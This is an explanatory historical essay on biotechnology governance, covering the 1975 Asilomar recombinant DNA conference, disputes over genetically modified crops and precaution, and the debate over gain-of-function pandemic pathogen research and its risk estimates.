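About 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, but 16 journalists and a few lawyers also came. Watson already regretted signing the letter and wanted to end the pause with or without new rules. He complained that nobody could measure the risks. On the last evening the lawyers told the scientists that they might be personally liable for an accident. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg recalled that this "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers stayed up late writing a statement, and nearly everyone accepted it the next morning.

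Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, concluded that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. Their main principle was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels, each of which added to the precautions of the one before:

| Level | Examples of experiments | Main precautions added |
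| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, plugged or mechanical pipettes |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; most DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that produces a fine spray |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses, or random pieces of DNA from mammals and birds | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria and vectors |
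| High | Organisms that might cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria and vectors |

A vector is the plasmid or virus that carries the new DNA into a cell. Random pieces of mammalian DNA ranked as riskier than frog DNA because they seemed more likely to contain viruses that could infect people.

The organisers expected biological barriers to contribute most to safety. Researchers would use bacteria unable to survive outside the laboratory, and vectors that could not move into other organisms. If a spill released a million bacteria, each with a one-in-100-million chance of surviving, the chance that any survived would be about 1%, whatever the staff did afterwards. Such estimates depend on the bacteria surviving as rarely as their designers expect, so Berg and colleagues insisted that researchers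 test the bacteria before relying on them.

The conference deferred some experiments altogether. These were cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make products harmful to people, animals or plants. The 10-litre limit was a threshold of scale, like the French rule on boiler walls, but the organisers gave no reason for choosing that volume. Ten litres of a dense culture holds roughly ten trillion bacteria. If all of them escaped, the one-in-100-million chance of survival would leave about 100,000 alive, so a barrier that works well for a small spill may not work for a large one.

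In most respects the statement relaxed the limits proposed in the 1974 letter. Scientists could now work with DNA from tumour viruses and antibiotic resistance genes if they had the right facilities. Berg and colleagues also called the risk categories interim and said protection should be strictest at first. They wanted regular workshops to reassess the rules, and research on whether laboratory bacteria could survive in nature. Starting with strict rules and loosening them later is one way to cope with the Collingridge dilemma.

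### The patent and other omitted subjects

At the opening session David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of gene splicing. He thought the ethical and political questions would obscure the technical ones. The organisers had briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but did not invite him.

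The subject of biological weapons seemed settled because governments had recently agreed to ban them. But the Soviet Union had begun a large secret weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. A longer discussion of weapons probably would not have revealed this.

The agenda also left out commerce, though some people at the meeting knew about a patent application that they did not disclose to the rest. Cohen had described the cloning method to Stanford's patent office in June 1974, a month before the letter appeared with his signature. Stanford applied for a patent that November, naming him and Boyer as the inventors. Morrow, who had not agreed to give up his own claim, wrote to Berg about the application on 23 January 1975. According to Cobb, Berg was horrified. Yi reports that Berg also feared publicity about the patent would derail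 the safety discussions. During the conference, another of Cohen's collaborators, Robert Helling, asked him about the application, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

The participants were deciding whether scientists could be trusted to regulate themselves, and most did not know that two signatories of the letter had a commercial interest in the outcome. The patent does not show that the pause was a cover for making money, however. Cohen and Boyer had asked others to delay work that might have made their method more valuable, and Cohen said that he would not profit personally.

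Cohen later argued that the patent would improve safety, because Stanford could require companies to follow the government's rules as a condition of a licence. In principle this filled a gap, since those rules bound only researchers with government funding.

### The US guidelines and the Cambridge hearings

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted interim rules based on the Asilomar statement almost at once. It published full guidelines on 23 June 1976, which, like the statement, combined physical barriers with disabled organisms. Critics complained that the NIH had relied on scientists who wanted to do the experiments, and that private companies could ignore the guidelines.

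On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a laboratory with P3 physical containment, the second strictest of four levels. The hearing lasted until one in the morning. Two Harvard biologists, Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, opposed the plan. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had long quarrelled with Harvard over its tax privileges and suggested to the press that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster.

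After a second hearing on 7 July, the council stopped recombinant DNA experiments in the city, for six months according to Leber and three according to Distillations. It also set up a review board of nine residents, among them a nun, an engineer and a community activist. They visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between Baltimore and Wald. In January 1977 they recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with additional precautions. The city wrote these recommendations into the first American law on recombinant DNA and created a committee to check that laboratories complied.

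The board's decision is good evidence that people outside the field could understand the technical arguments and reach a moderate conclusion. But Leber warns that historians have overstated the episode's importance. Sheldon Krimsky, a science policy scholar who had sat on the board, wrote one influential account. Harvard never used the laboratory for P3 experiments, because the NIH had relaxed its guidelines by the time builders finished it.

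Congress considered more than a dozen bills between 1976 and 1978 but passed none of them. One would have punished violations of the guidelines with fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment, and another would have given control to a commission made up mostly of non-scientists. Berg spent much of this time testifying instead of doing research, and told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

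Meanwhile, one research group had already broken the guidelines. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, began cloning the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. His group learned of the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria for another month and eventually destroyed them. There is no sign that this harmed anyone, but neither the NIH rules nor the colleagues who knew about the breach stopped the work promptly.

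### Testing the feared accident

By then scientists were trying to measure risks that Watson had called unmeasurable. A group at the NIH used polyoma, a mouse virus that, like SV40, can cause tumours in rodents. Polyoma infects mice easily, so if cloned viral DNA could escape from bacteria and start an infection, tests on injected mice should detect it.

*Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) measured how infectious the DNA was without the virus's protein coat. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less infectious than whole virus particles, but between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram was still enough to infect a typical mouse. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times that dose, did not become infected.

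In companion experiments, the group gave mice living *E. coli* that carried polyoma DNA, both by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected. Some injected preparations containing two joined copies of the viral DNA did cause infections, but far less readily than the virus itself. Putting a tumour virus into gut bacteria therefore seemed to make it much less dangerous, the opposite of what Pollack had feared.

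The experiments tested one virus in weakened bacteria, so they showed little about toxin genes or about bacteria built to survive outdoors. Other discoveries also reassured scientists. Biologists found that animal genes contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria cannot remove. A bacterium that picked up a random piece of mammalian DNA therefore usually could not make its protein.

The Asilomar organisers had promised to revise the rules, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in late 1978. By the early 1980s, most routine cloning in *E. coli* K-12 needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

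### Was the pause a success?

Many scientists regard Asilomar as a model of responsible self-regulation. They can point out that researchers stopped before anyone was hurt, resumed most work seven months later, and relaxed the rules as evidence came in. No known epidemic has come from the cloning experiments discussed at the conference. Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder* that the safety protocols are still in force in the United States and have influenced rules worldwide.

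The lack of accidents does not show that the precautions were necessary, because the polyoma results suggest that the most feared experiment would probably have been harmless without them. Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of". The evidence of the late 1970s supported him, but the signatories of the 1974 letter did not have it. They had to decide whether to wait a few months for more information when the possible harm was contagious and nobody knew how likely it was.

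Delaying research could also lead to deaths. At an earlier safety meeting in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale had warned that precautions would slow cancer research, and said that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives it could save. If a seven-month delay had held up a treatment that saved 1,000 people a year, about 580 people would have died as a result. But Black's comparison assumes that an accident would kill only a few people, and an infection might spread and kill many more.

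Judging by insulin, the delay to useful products was modest. Competitors who wanted to clone the natural human insulin gene needed a laboratory at P4, the strictest containment level. The guidelines were mainly aimed at unknown fragments of natural DNA, so Boyer, who co-founded the company Genentech in 1976, avoided this requirement by having chemists build the gene from scratch. Bacteria were producing human insulin by September 1978, and people with diabetes could use animal insulin in the meantime. The lasting burden was probably greater for basic researchers, who had to find special laboratories for experiments that turned out to be safe.

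Other critics think the conference was too narrow in scope. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, complained at the time that his colleagues had considered only immediate dangers to health. He worried that moving genes between bacteria and higher organisms might have slow effects on evolution, and he doubted that scientists alone should decide whether to take that power. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, had told participants that weighing risks against benefits was "a social decision".

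In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but "has engendered reactive distrust". The exclusion of Signer and the silence about the patent support the first part of this argument. The second part is harder to test, since people had other reasons to distrust biotechnology, including the companies that sold it. The Cambridge board's work also suggests that the organisers had less to fear from outsiders than they thought. But the board took five months, while Berg's group had only three and a half days to find rules that nearly everyone in the room would accept.

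### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers invited social scientists, activists, Indigenous people and young researchers as well as biologists. The agenda included biological weapons, the use of AI in biology, public involvement, and synthetic cells, including "mirror life" (microbes built from mirror-image molecules).

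The barriers of 1975 do not suit some of the newer work. Researchers now envisage engineered microbes that would live in concrete and repair its cracks (Greenfieldboyce, 2025). Such microbes must survive outside the laboratory to be useful. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that farmers already use nitrogen-fixing bacteria on millions of acres in the United States. One group at the meeting discussed safety levels for deliberate releases, modelled on those for laboratories. When someone asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency already had a way to measure such risks, they were told it did not.

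The participants spent about three months drafting and endorsing short documents called "entreaties", and published the 27 that at least 10% of attendees supported. An entreaty could therefore be published with the support of about 30 of the roughly 300 attendees, even if most of the others opposed it. The participants did not agree on a single set of rules, or even on one statement for each theme. Some entreaties contain detailed proposals, such as limits on access to biological data that could help someone misuse AI, but none is binding.

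The wider range of people and subjects at the 2025 meeting probably made agreement harder. The 1975 meeting also had an unusual advantage, because its participants had already stopped work and needed a decision before they could start again. Despite its broad agenda, the 2025 meeting hardly touched on the genetic engineering of human embryos or on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Cobb says the organisers had not wanted to leave these subjects out and had specifically highlighted the virus experiments.

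## Genetically modified crops and the precautionary principle

*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* (Beeckman and Rüdelsheim, 2020) traces many current laboratory containment rules to the American guidelines that followed Asilomar. Such rules are little help with crops, which have to grow in open fields. Farmers first planted genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996, most of which carried a gene from another species. Europe and the United States soon adopted opposite rules for these crops.

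### The first crops and the objections to them

The first genetically modified food in American shops, a slow-softening tomato introduced in 1994, sold poorly. The modified crops that spread from 1996 were designed for farmers. The weedkiller glyphosate blocks an enzyme that plants need. Monsanto gave soybeans a bacterial gene for a version of the enzyme that glyphosate does not block, so a farmer could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Monsanto and other companies also sold "Bt" maize and cotton, which make a protein from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that kills certain caterpillars.

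Critics worried that a new protein might be poisonous or cause allergies. In the mid-1990s the seed company Pioneer put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans meant for animal feed. Tests showed that people allergic to Brazil nuts would probably react to the beans, and Pioneer dropped them. Both sides could cite the case, critics to prove the hazard and supporters to prove that testing worked.

Some people also feared that pollen would carry the new genes to wild plants and create weeds that farmers could not kill. Weeds can also become resistant without acquiring a gene from the crop. Suppose one weed in a million can survive glyphosate, and each year's spraying kills 99% of the others. The resistant share rises about a hundredfold a year at first, reaching roughly half after three years. Seeds lying dormant in the soil slow this down, but resistant weeds did become a serious problem on American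 farms.

Farmers who bought patented seed usually had to agree not to save the harvest for replanting. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Monsanto against an Indiana farmer who had bought soybeans from a grain store and grown new crops from them. Feeding trials could not settle whether companies should have this much control over seed, or whether modified food should be labelled. Many shoppers wanted to decide for themselves whether to eat modified food, while manufacturers said a label would look like a warning about food that was no more dangerous than conventional food.

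### Pusztai's potatoes

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that modified potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. His institute suspended him within days. The potatoes contained a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that protects plants against insects.

Pusztai and a pathologist, Stanley Ewen, published part of the work in *The Lancet* in October 1999. They fed rats modified potatoes, ordinary potatoes, or ordinary potatoes with the lectin added for ten days. Each kind was served raw or boiled, and six rats ate each of the six diets. Ewen and Pusztai included the diets with added lectin to separate the effect of the lectin from that of the genetic modification. They attributed a thickening of the stomach lining mainly to the lectin, but thought the modification itself might have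 contributed to changes in the intestines.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had already reviewed the unpublished data and called the work flawed in design, execution and analysis. According to a commentary in the same issue of *The Lancet*, there were too few rats, their diet was poor in protein, and no group ate potatoes modified without the lectin gene. Such a group would have shown whether the modification process had an effect of its own. Small groups and many measurements also make false positives likely. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64%.

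In 2007 another team fed rats rice carrying the snowdrop gene for 90 days. The team found several differences between these rats and rats fed ordinary rice, but judged none of them harmful. It said it could not draw a conclusion about safety because it had not included a group fed ordinary rice with added lectin, a control Pusztai had used. A 2012 review of 24 long-term and multigenerational feeding studies of other modified crops found no sign of harm. Pusztai's results are therefore poor evidence that genetic modification is dangerous in general, though they leave some doubt about this lectin, which no company had put on the market in a food crop.

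### Losey's monarch butterflies

In May 1999 John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that pollen from Bt maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. Monarch caterpillars eat only milkweed, which often grows in and around maize fields. Losey's team dusted some milkweed leaves with Bt pollen and some with ordinary maize pollen, and left others clean. They put five caterpillars on each leaf, using five leaves per treatment. After four days, 44% of the caterpillars on the leaves with Bt pollen had died, and none of the others had.

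The experiment showed that the pollen could harm caterpillars, but it provided little evidence of how likely that harm was in the wild. Losey had matched the amount of pollen to field conditions by eye, and the caterpillars had only pollen-dusted leaves to eat. Nobody knew how many wild caterpillars were exposed to that much pollen.

American and Canadian scientists measured this over the next two years and reported in 2001 that pollen from the most common types of Bt maize had no acute effect at the densities found in fields. One type, Event 176, was much more poisonous, but it made up less than 2% of American maize and soon left the market. A later study exposed caterpillars to Bt pollen for their whole development and found that about 24% fewer became adults. Only about 2.4% of the breeding population would face such exposure, so the estimated loss was about 0.6% of the population (0.24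 × 0.024).

The public argument concentrated on the pollen, but glyphosate may have hurt the monarchs more, because it kills milkweed. By one estimate, the Midwest lost 58% of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010, as farmers sprayed glyphosate on crops modified to tolerate it. Other researchers, using museum specimens, dated the decline of both milkweed and monarchs to around the middle of the 20th century, long before modified crops.

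### Opposite rules and the trade dispute

In 1986 the US government decided that existing agencies could regulate biotechnology under existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration said in 1992 that it would judge a new food by its contents, whatever the method of breeding, an approach called regulation by product. Developers mostly consulted the agency voluntarily. The European Community had chosen regulation by process in 1990, requiring approval before anyone released a genetically modified organism.

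The European approach treated similar plants differently depending on how they were made. Breeders had long used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and Sørensen (2026), in *EU Trilogue Opens Regulatory Pathway For Plants Developed Using New Genomic Techniques*, notes that plants produced this way are exempt from the rules for genetically modified ones. The American approach also depended partly on method, since the Department of Agriculture often regulated a plant because its developer had used DNA from a plant pest.

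Europeans also had a recent reason to distrust food regulators. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, but in March 1996 they admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. Modified soybeans arrived that autumn. The European Union (EU) stopped approving modified crops in late 1998, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing. Approvals resumed in May 2004, after the EU passed those rules.

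In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization that the EU had a moratorium on approving genetically modified crops. The EU denied this. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay. The panel also ruled against six member states' bans on particular crops. WTO rules let a country restrict food for safety reasons if a risk assessment supports the restriction, or provisionally if there is too little evidence for an assessment. The EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the banned crops, so the governments could not claim that the evidence was insufficient.

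The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe, or whether the precautionary principle was part of general international law. Its ruling had little effect on what European farmers grew. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban the cultivation of modified crops for reasons other than safety, and many have done so while importing modified soybeans for animal feed.

### The 2016 review

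In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed more than 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten modified food for about 20 years, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten little. It found no differences in cancer, obesity, kidney disease or allergies that suggested the crops were a cause. A comparison of whole countries can miss a small effect, though, and because modified food was not labelled, it was hard to compare individual Americans who ate it with those who did not.

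The committee found that Bt crops had generally reduced insecticide use. It called resistant weeds a major agricultural problem and found no evidence that modified crops had made national yields grow faster. It recommended regulating plants by their traits, not by how they were made. Sheldon Krimsky, who had sat on the Cambridge review board in 1976, and a colleague reported that six of the committee's 20 members had financial conflicts of interest that the report did not disclose. That is a reason to treat the report with care, but other national academies and regulators have reached similar conclusions on food safety.

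### Forbidding action and inaction alike

Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle applies to Bt eggplant, because a rule against any step that might cause serious harm would forbid both approving the crop and refusing it. Approval might harm people or wildlife, while refusal leaves farmers spraying insecticide against a caterpillar that bores into the fruit. In a randomised trial in Bangladesh, farmers who grew Bt eggplant spent 37.5% less on pesticides per hectare and harvested about 51% more.

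Defenders reply that the principle only shifts the burden of proof. They argue that the developer knows the product best and stands to profit from it, so it should have to show that the product is safe before the regulator approves it. Governments already require this for new medicines, and few people regard the requirement as a ban.

This is a good defence if the developer can meet the standard. But even a trial in which 3,000 people come to no harm rules out only rates of harm above about one in 1,000, and no trial can provide certainty. The burden of proof also applies only to the new product, so nobody has to show that the old insecticides are safe. In 2000 the European Commission addressed much of this in guidance that calls for proportionate, provisional precautions and a comparison of the consequences of acting and not acting. A court that applies the principle without such limits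 can easily produce the result Sunstein predicted.

### Golden rice and the cost of delay

Golden rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* cites World Health Organization data that a lack of vitamin A blinds up to 500,000 children a year, half of whom die within 12 months. Golden rice's inventors, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, published the first version in 2000 and donated the technology for humanitarian use, so the usual complaint about corporate control was weaker against it.

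In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in introducing Golden Rice had cost India about 1.4 million years of life over a decade. Their estimate depends on the rice having been ready in the early 2000s, and the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover argued that it was not. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a later one yielded poorly in trials, so breeders had to switch to another version. Vitamin pills and other programmes also reduced the benefit the rice could have provided. In Philippine surveys, the share of young children short of vitamin A fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008, though it later rose somewhat.

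If vitamin A deficiency kills 250,000 people a year and golden rice would prevent even 1% of those deaths, each year of delay means 2,500 more deaths. But nobody has shown how many deaths golden rice would prevent in ordinary use.

The Philippines approved golden rice for food in 2019 and for planting in 2021. The Genetic Literacy Project, a group that favours biotechnology, reports in *From potential to progress* (2023) that the first harvest in 2022 came to just over 100 tons. That is enough for roughly 500 people for a year at Philippine levels of rice consumption.

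### The Philippine courts

Philippine courts had already applied the precautionary principle to Bt eggplant. In 2012, the farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others sued over field trials (Ong, 2024, *MASIPAG v. Secretary of the Department of Agriculture*). The Court of Appeals stopped the trials in 2013, and in December 2015 the Supreme Court upheld that ruling and suspended new applications for all genetically modified organisms. Seven months later, it set its decision aside because the trials had finished before the first ruling, leaving nothing to stop.

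The same groups sued again in October 2022 over both the eggplant and golden rice. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for growing the two crops commercially. Justice Ong wrote that "conflicting scientific views and uncertainties" created potentially grave threats. The court barred planting until the government submitted proof of safety and met all legal requirements.

Under the Rio Declaration, uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection. The court went further and treated uncertainty as grounds for a ban. Opponents can always say that a developer has not met a standard of "proof of safety". In the part of the decision that explains why the court intervened, Ong does not weigh the risk that children might go without vitamin A.

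The court's procedural complaints were stronger. Regulators admitted in the hearings that they did no independent monitoring, although their rules required monitoring. Permits for commercial growing no longer expired. A local biosafety committee for one golden rice trial had no elected official until after the government had approved the trial. One of the eggplant's developers suggested that shoppers could recognise it by its appearance, and Ong replied that not all consumers know eggplants well enough to do so. The court could have dealt with most of these faults with less disruption by ordering monitoring and labels while limited planting continued.

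Greenpeace called the ruling a "monumental win" for Filipino farmers. In *More national scientists, academicians and top scientists signed* (2024), the national science academy, NAST PHL, objected to the delay. The Inquirer reported that the court modified its decision in August 2024 but kept the order against both crops. The rice's developer appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Meanwhile, Philippine farmers were growing modified maize on 741,000 hectares.

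In April 2026, regulators approved another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc. MASIPAG demanded a halt to its planting, and one of its officers warned in Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* that company-owned seed would push small farmers into debt. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a workshop that autumn where this pro-biotechnology group and an industry association taught judges, including representatives of the Supreme Court, about genetically modified crops. Opponents have some reason to object to ISAAA teaching judges, because it had been a party to the earlier eggplant case.

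### Europe's rules for gene-edited plants

Newer methods such as CRISPR can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place without adding a gene from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with new mutation techniques still fell under the rules for modified organisms. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and Parliament and the member governments adopted them on 17 June 2026. They divide plants made with these "new genomic techniques" (NGTs) into two categories:

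| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic changes | Limited, and possible through conventional breeding | More extensive or complex |
| Before sale | Authorities verify the category | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| Labels | Seed only | Seed and food |
| Can a country ban cultivation? | No, treated like conventional plants | Yes |
| Organic farming | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The EU has moved some way towards regulation by product. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make known insecticides cannot qualify as NGT-1, however small the genetic change. This keeps stricter control over the two traits that caused most of the early disputes. But a plant that tolerates weedkiller through a radiation-induced mutation is still exempt from the rules, although it can encourage resistant weeds in the same way.

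Shoppers who want to avoid NGT-1 food will have to rely on organic products, which may contain technically unavoidable traces, or on suppliers who choose to exclude such plants. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that companies can still patent edited plants, except for traits that occur in nature or result from biological breeding, and that farmers keep the right to save seed. Applicants for NGT-1 status must disclose relevant patents, and patent holders must say whether they will license them on fair terms. According to Mondaq's *Agritech Thymes*, nobody checks these statements during verification.

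The new law took effect on 16 July 2026, but most of it will not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old rules. The Commission still has to write the detailed verification requirements, and collected comments on them until 28 September 2026. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the EU still has no comparable route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

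## Engineered pathogens and mirror life

Since 2011, scientists and governments have argued over whether researchers should make some viruses more dangerous in order to study them. People call this gain-of-function research, although the term covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of these experiments threaten nobody. The dispute is about the few that might help a pathogen spread between people or kill more of those it infects.

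### The bird flu studies of 2011

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. That September Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar result by a different method. The NIH had helped pay for both studies.

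*COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* reports that a board advising the US government on biosecurity asked for a halt to publication while it considered whether someone could use the details to make a weapon. In early 2012, flu researchers from several countries announced a 60-day pause on such experiments, which lasted more than eight months. Both papers came out in full that May and June, according to Scientific American's *Deadly Pandemic Bird Flu Details Finally Are Made Public*. Withholding the methods might have achieved less than the board hoped, because Fouchier had already announced one of the most useful facts, that the virus could change in this way.

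Safety lapses at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, revived the dispute in 2014. That October the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more harmful, or better at spreading between mammals through the air. It also asked researchers who already had grants for such experiments to stop them voluntarily. About 18 National Institutes of Health (NIH) projects may have fit this description. Disease surveillance and vaccine development continued.

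### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the funding pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* and estimated the risk of a pandemic. American laboratories working with dangerous pathogens at the second-highest level of containment had reported four staff infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. In models of how flu spreads, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

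Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was about seven billion when Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote. Nobody knew how deadly an altered strain would be, so they used death rates from 1% to H5N1's 60%. Multiplying these figures gives about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The article gives 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like an error, because only a figure close to 17 million fits the article's final estimate of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Most of the gap between the two ends of that final range comes from the uncertain death rate.

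They offered this as an illustration for others to correct. They said it might be too high, for example, because laboratories that did such work often had extra protection, or too low because some countries had weaker safety standards than the United States.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, recalculated the risk for his own laboratory. He began with a lower infection rate, because none of the four infections had involved a virus and only ten people had access to his facility. He assumed that sealed cabinets, working in pairs and training reduced the chance of infection at least another tenfold, and he allowed for vaccination and antiviral drugs. He divided the chance of onward spread by 100 because a vaccinated, treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because the worker would go into quarantine, and by two because the virus had adapted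 to ferrets instead of people.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance that a worker becomes infected | 0.2% | under 0.0001% | 2,000 times |
| Chance that the infection then spreads widely | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 times |
| Yearly chance of both | 0.01% to 0.1% | under 1 in 33 billion | about 40 million times |

The chance of onward spread therefore explains more of the gap than the chance of infection does, and nearly all of its share comes from the two divisions by 100. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) answered that clinical data suggested drugs and vaccination would make a worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They found no data to support the figure for quarantine.

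Fouchier also multiplied the reductions from antiviral treatment and quarantine as if they were independent. Both measures depend on somebody noticing the exposure, so they can fail together. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, the two measures together could reduce the chance of spread only about tenfold, rather than the 10,000-fold Fouchier calculated.

The other half of his calculation has similar problems. By the 3/n rule of thumb, a record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate as high as 0.15%, barely below the 0.2% he was disputing. Many of the workers in those records had received vaccines and drugs, so reducing the rate again to account for these counts their effect twice. In the CDC incidents, staff sent out material that they wrongly believed was harmless or uncontaminated. Even the best cabinets in the sending laboratory cannot protect people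 in the receiving laboratory from that mistake.

Fouchier was right that a well-run laboratory can be much safer than the average one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a full assessment should account for this. But his figure of once in 33 billion years leaves out the chance that the safety argument itself is wrong. A one-in-1,000 chance that some flaw makes his laboratory no safer than the low end of the 2014 risk estimate would add a risk of one in ten million a year, more than 3,000 times his figure. Accidents happen in high-containment laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016, and lists SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing.

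The consultants Gryphon Scientific later estimated a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that accidents in this research across the United States would cause a pandemic, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. That is probably lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for a single laboratory, but far closer to theirs than to Fouchier's. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents.

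### Disputed benefits

Before the ferret experiments, some flu experts doubted that H5N1 could ever cause a pandemic. Supporters of the work say it showed the threat was real, and that health officials can look for the same genetic changes in wild viruses to decide which strains need vaccines first. CDC scientists reported sending teams to Cambodia because viruses there carried some of these changes.

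Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began, so nobody could tell whether the warnings were about the right viruses. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning signs, and when the sign later appeared in some samples, it did not change how the virus behaved. Several countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no effect of the results on policy.

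They wanted to compare the research with other uses of the same money, such as surveillance or new treatments, most of which could not start a pandemic. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) based a similar position on the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of the ethics of medical experiments. The code allows researchers to put lives at risk only for benefits that are large enough and that they cannot get more safely.

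Fouchier's defence of the safety of his virus also weakened the case for its usefulness. In 2011 he had called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but by 2015 he was arguing that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly between people. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that if only a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, which would still be very high, but three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false. This is a strong objection to using the results for surveillance, but it matters less for Fouchier's other aim, to understand how any virus becomes airborne.

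Fouchier pointed out that natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, so the next one was much more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. But this supports the research only if the research makes natural pandemics less deadly. If an accident would kill as many people as a natural pandemic, each laboratory would have to reduce deaths from natural flu pandemics by 0.3% to 3% to offset the risk of an accident, based on the 2014 figures. On Fouchier's figures, almost any benefit would be enough, which is why the disagreement over probabilities mattered so much.

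### From case-by-case review to a ban

The funding pause ended in December 2017. From then on, a government panel had to review experiments likely to create a potential pandemic pathogen before the NIH could pay for them. In 2024 the government combined this system with its other rules on dangerous biological research.

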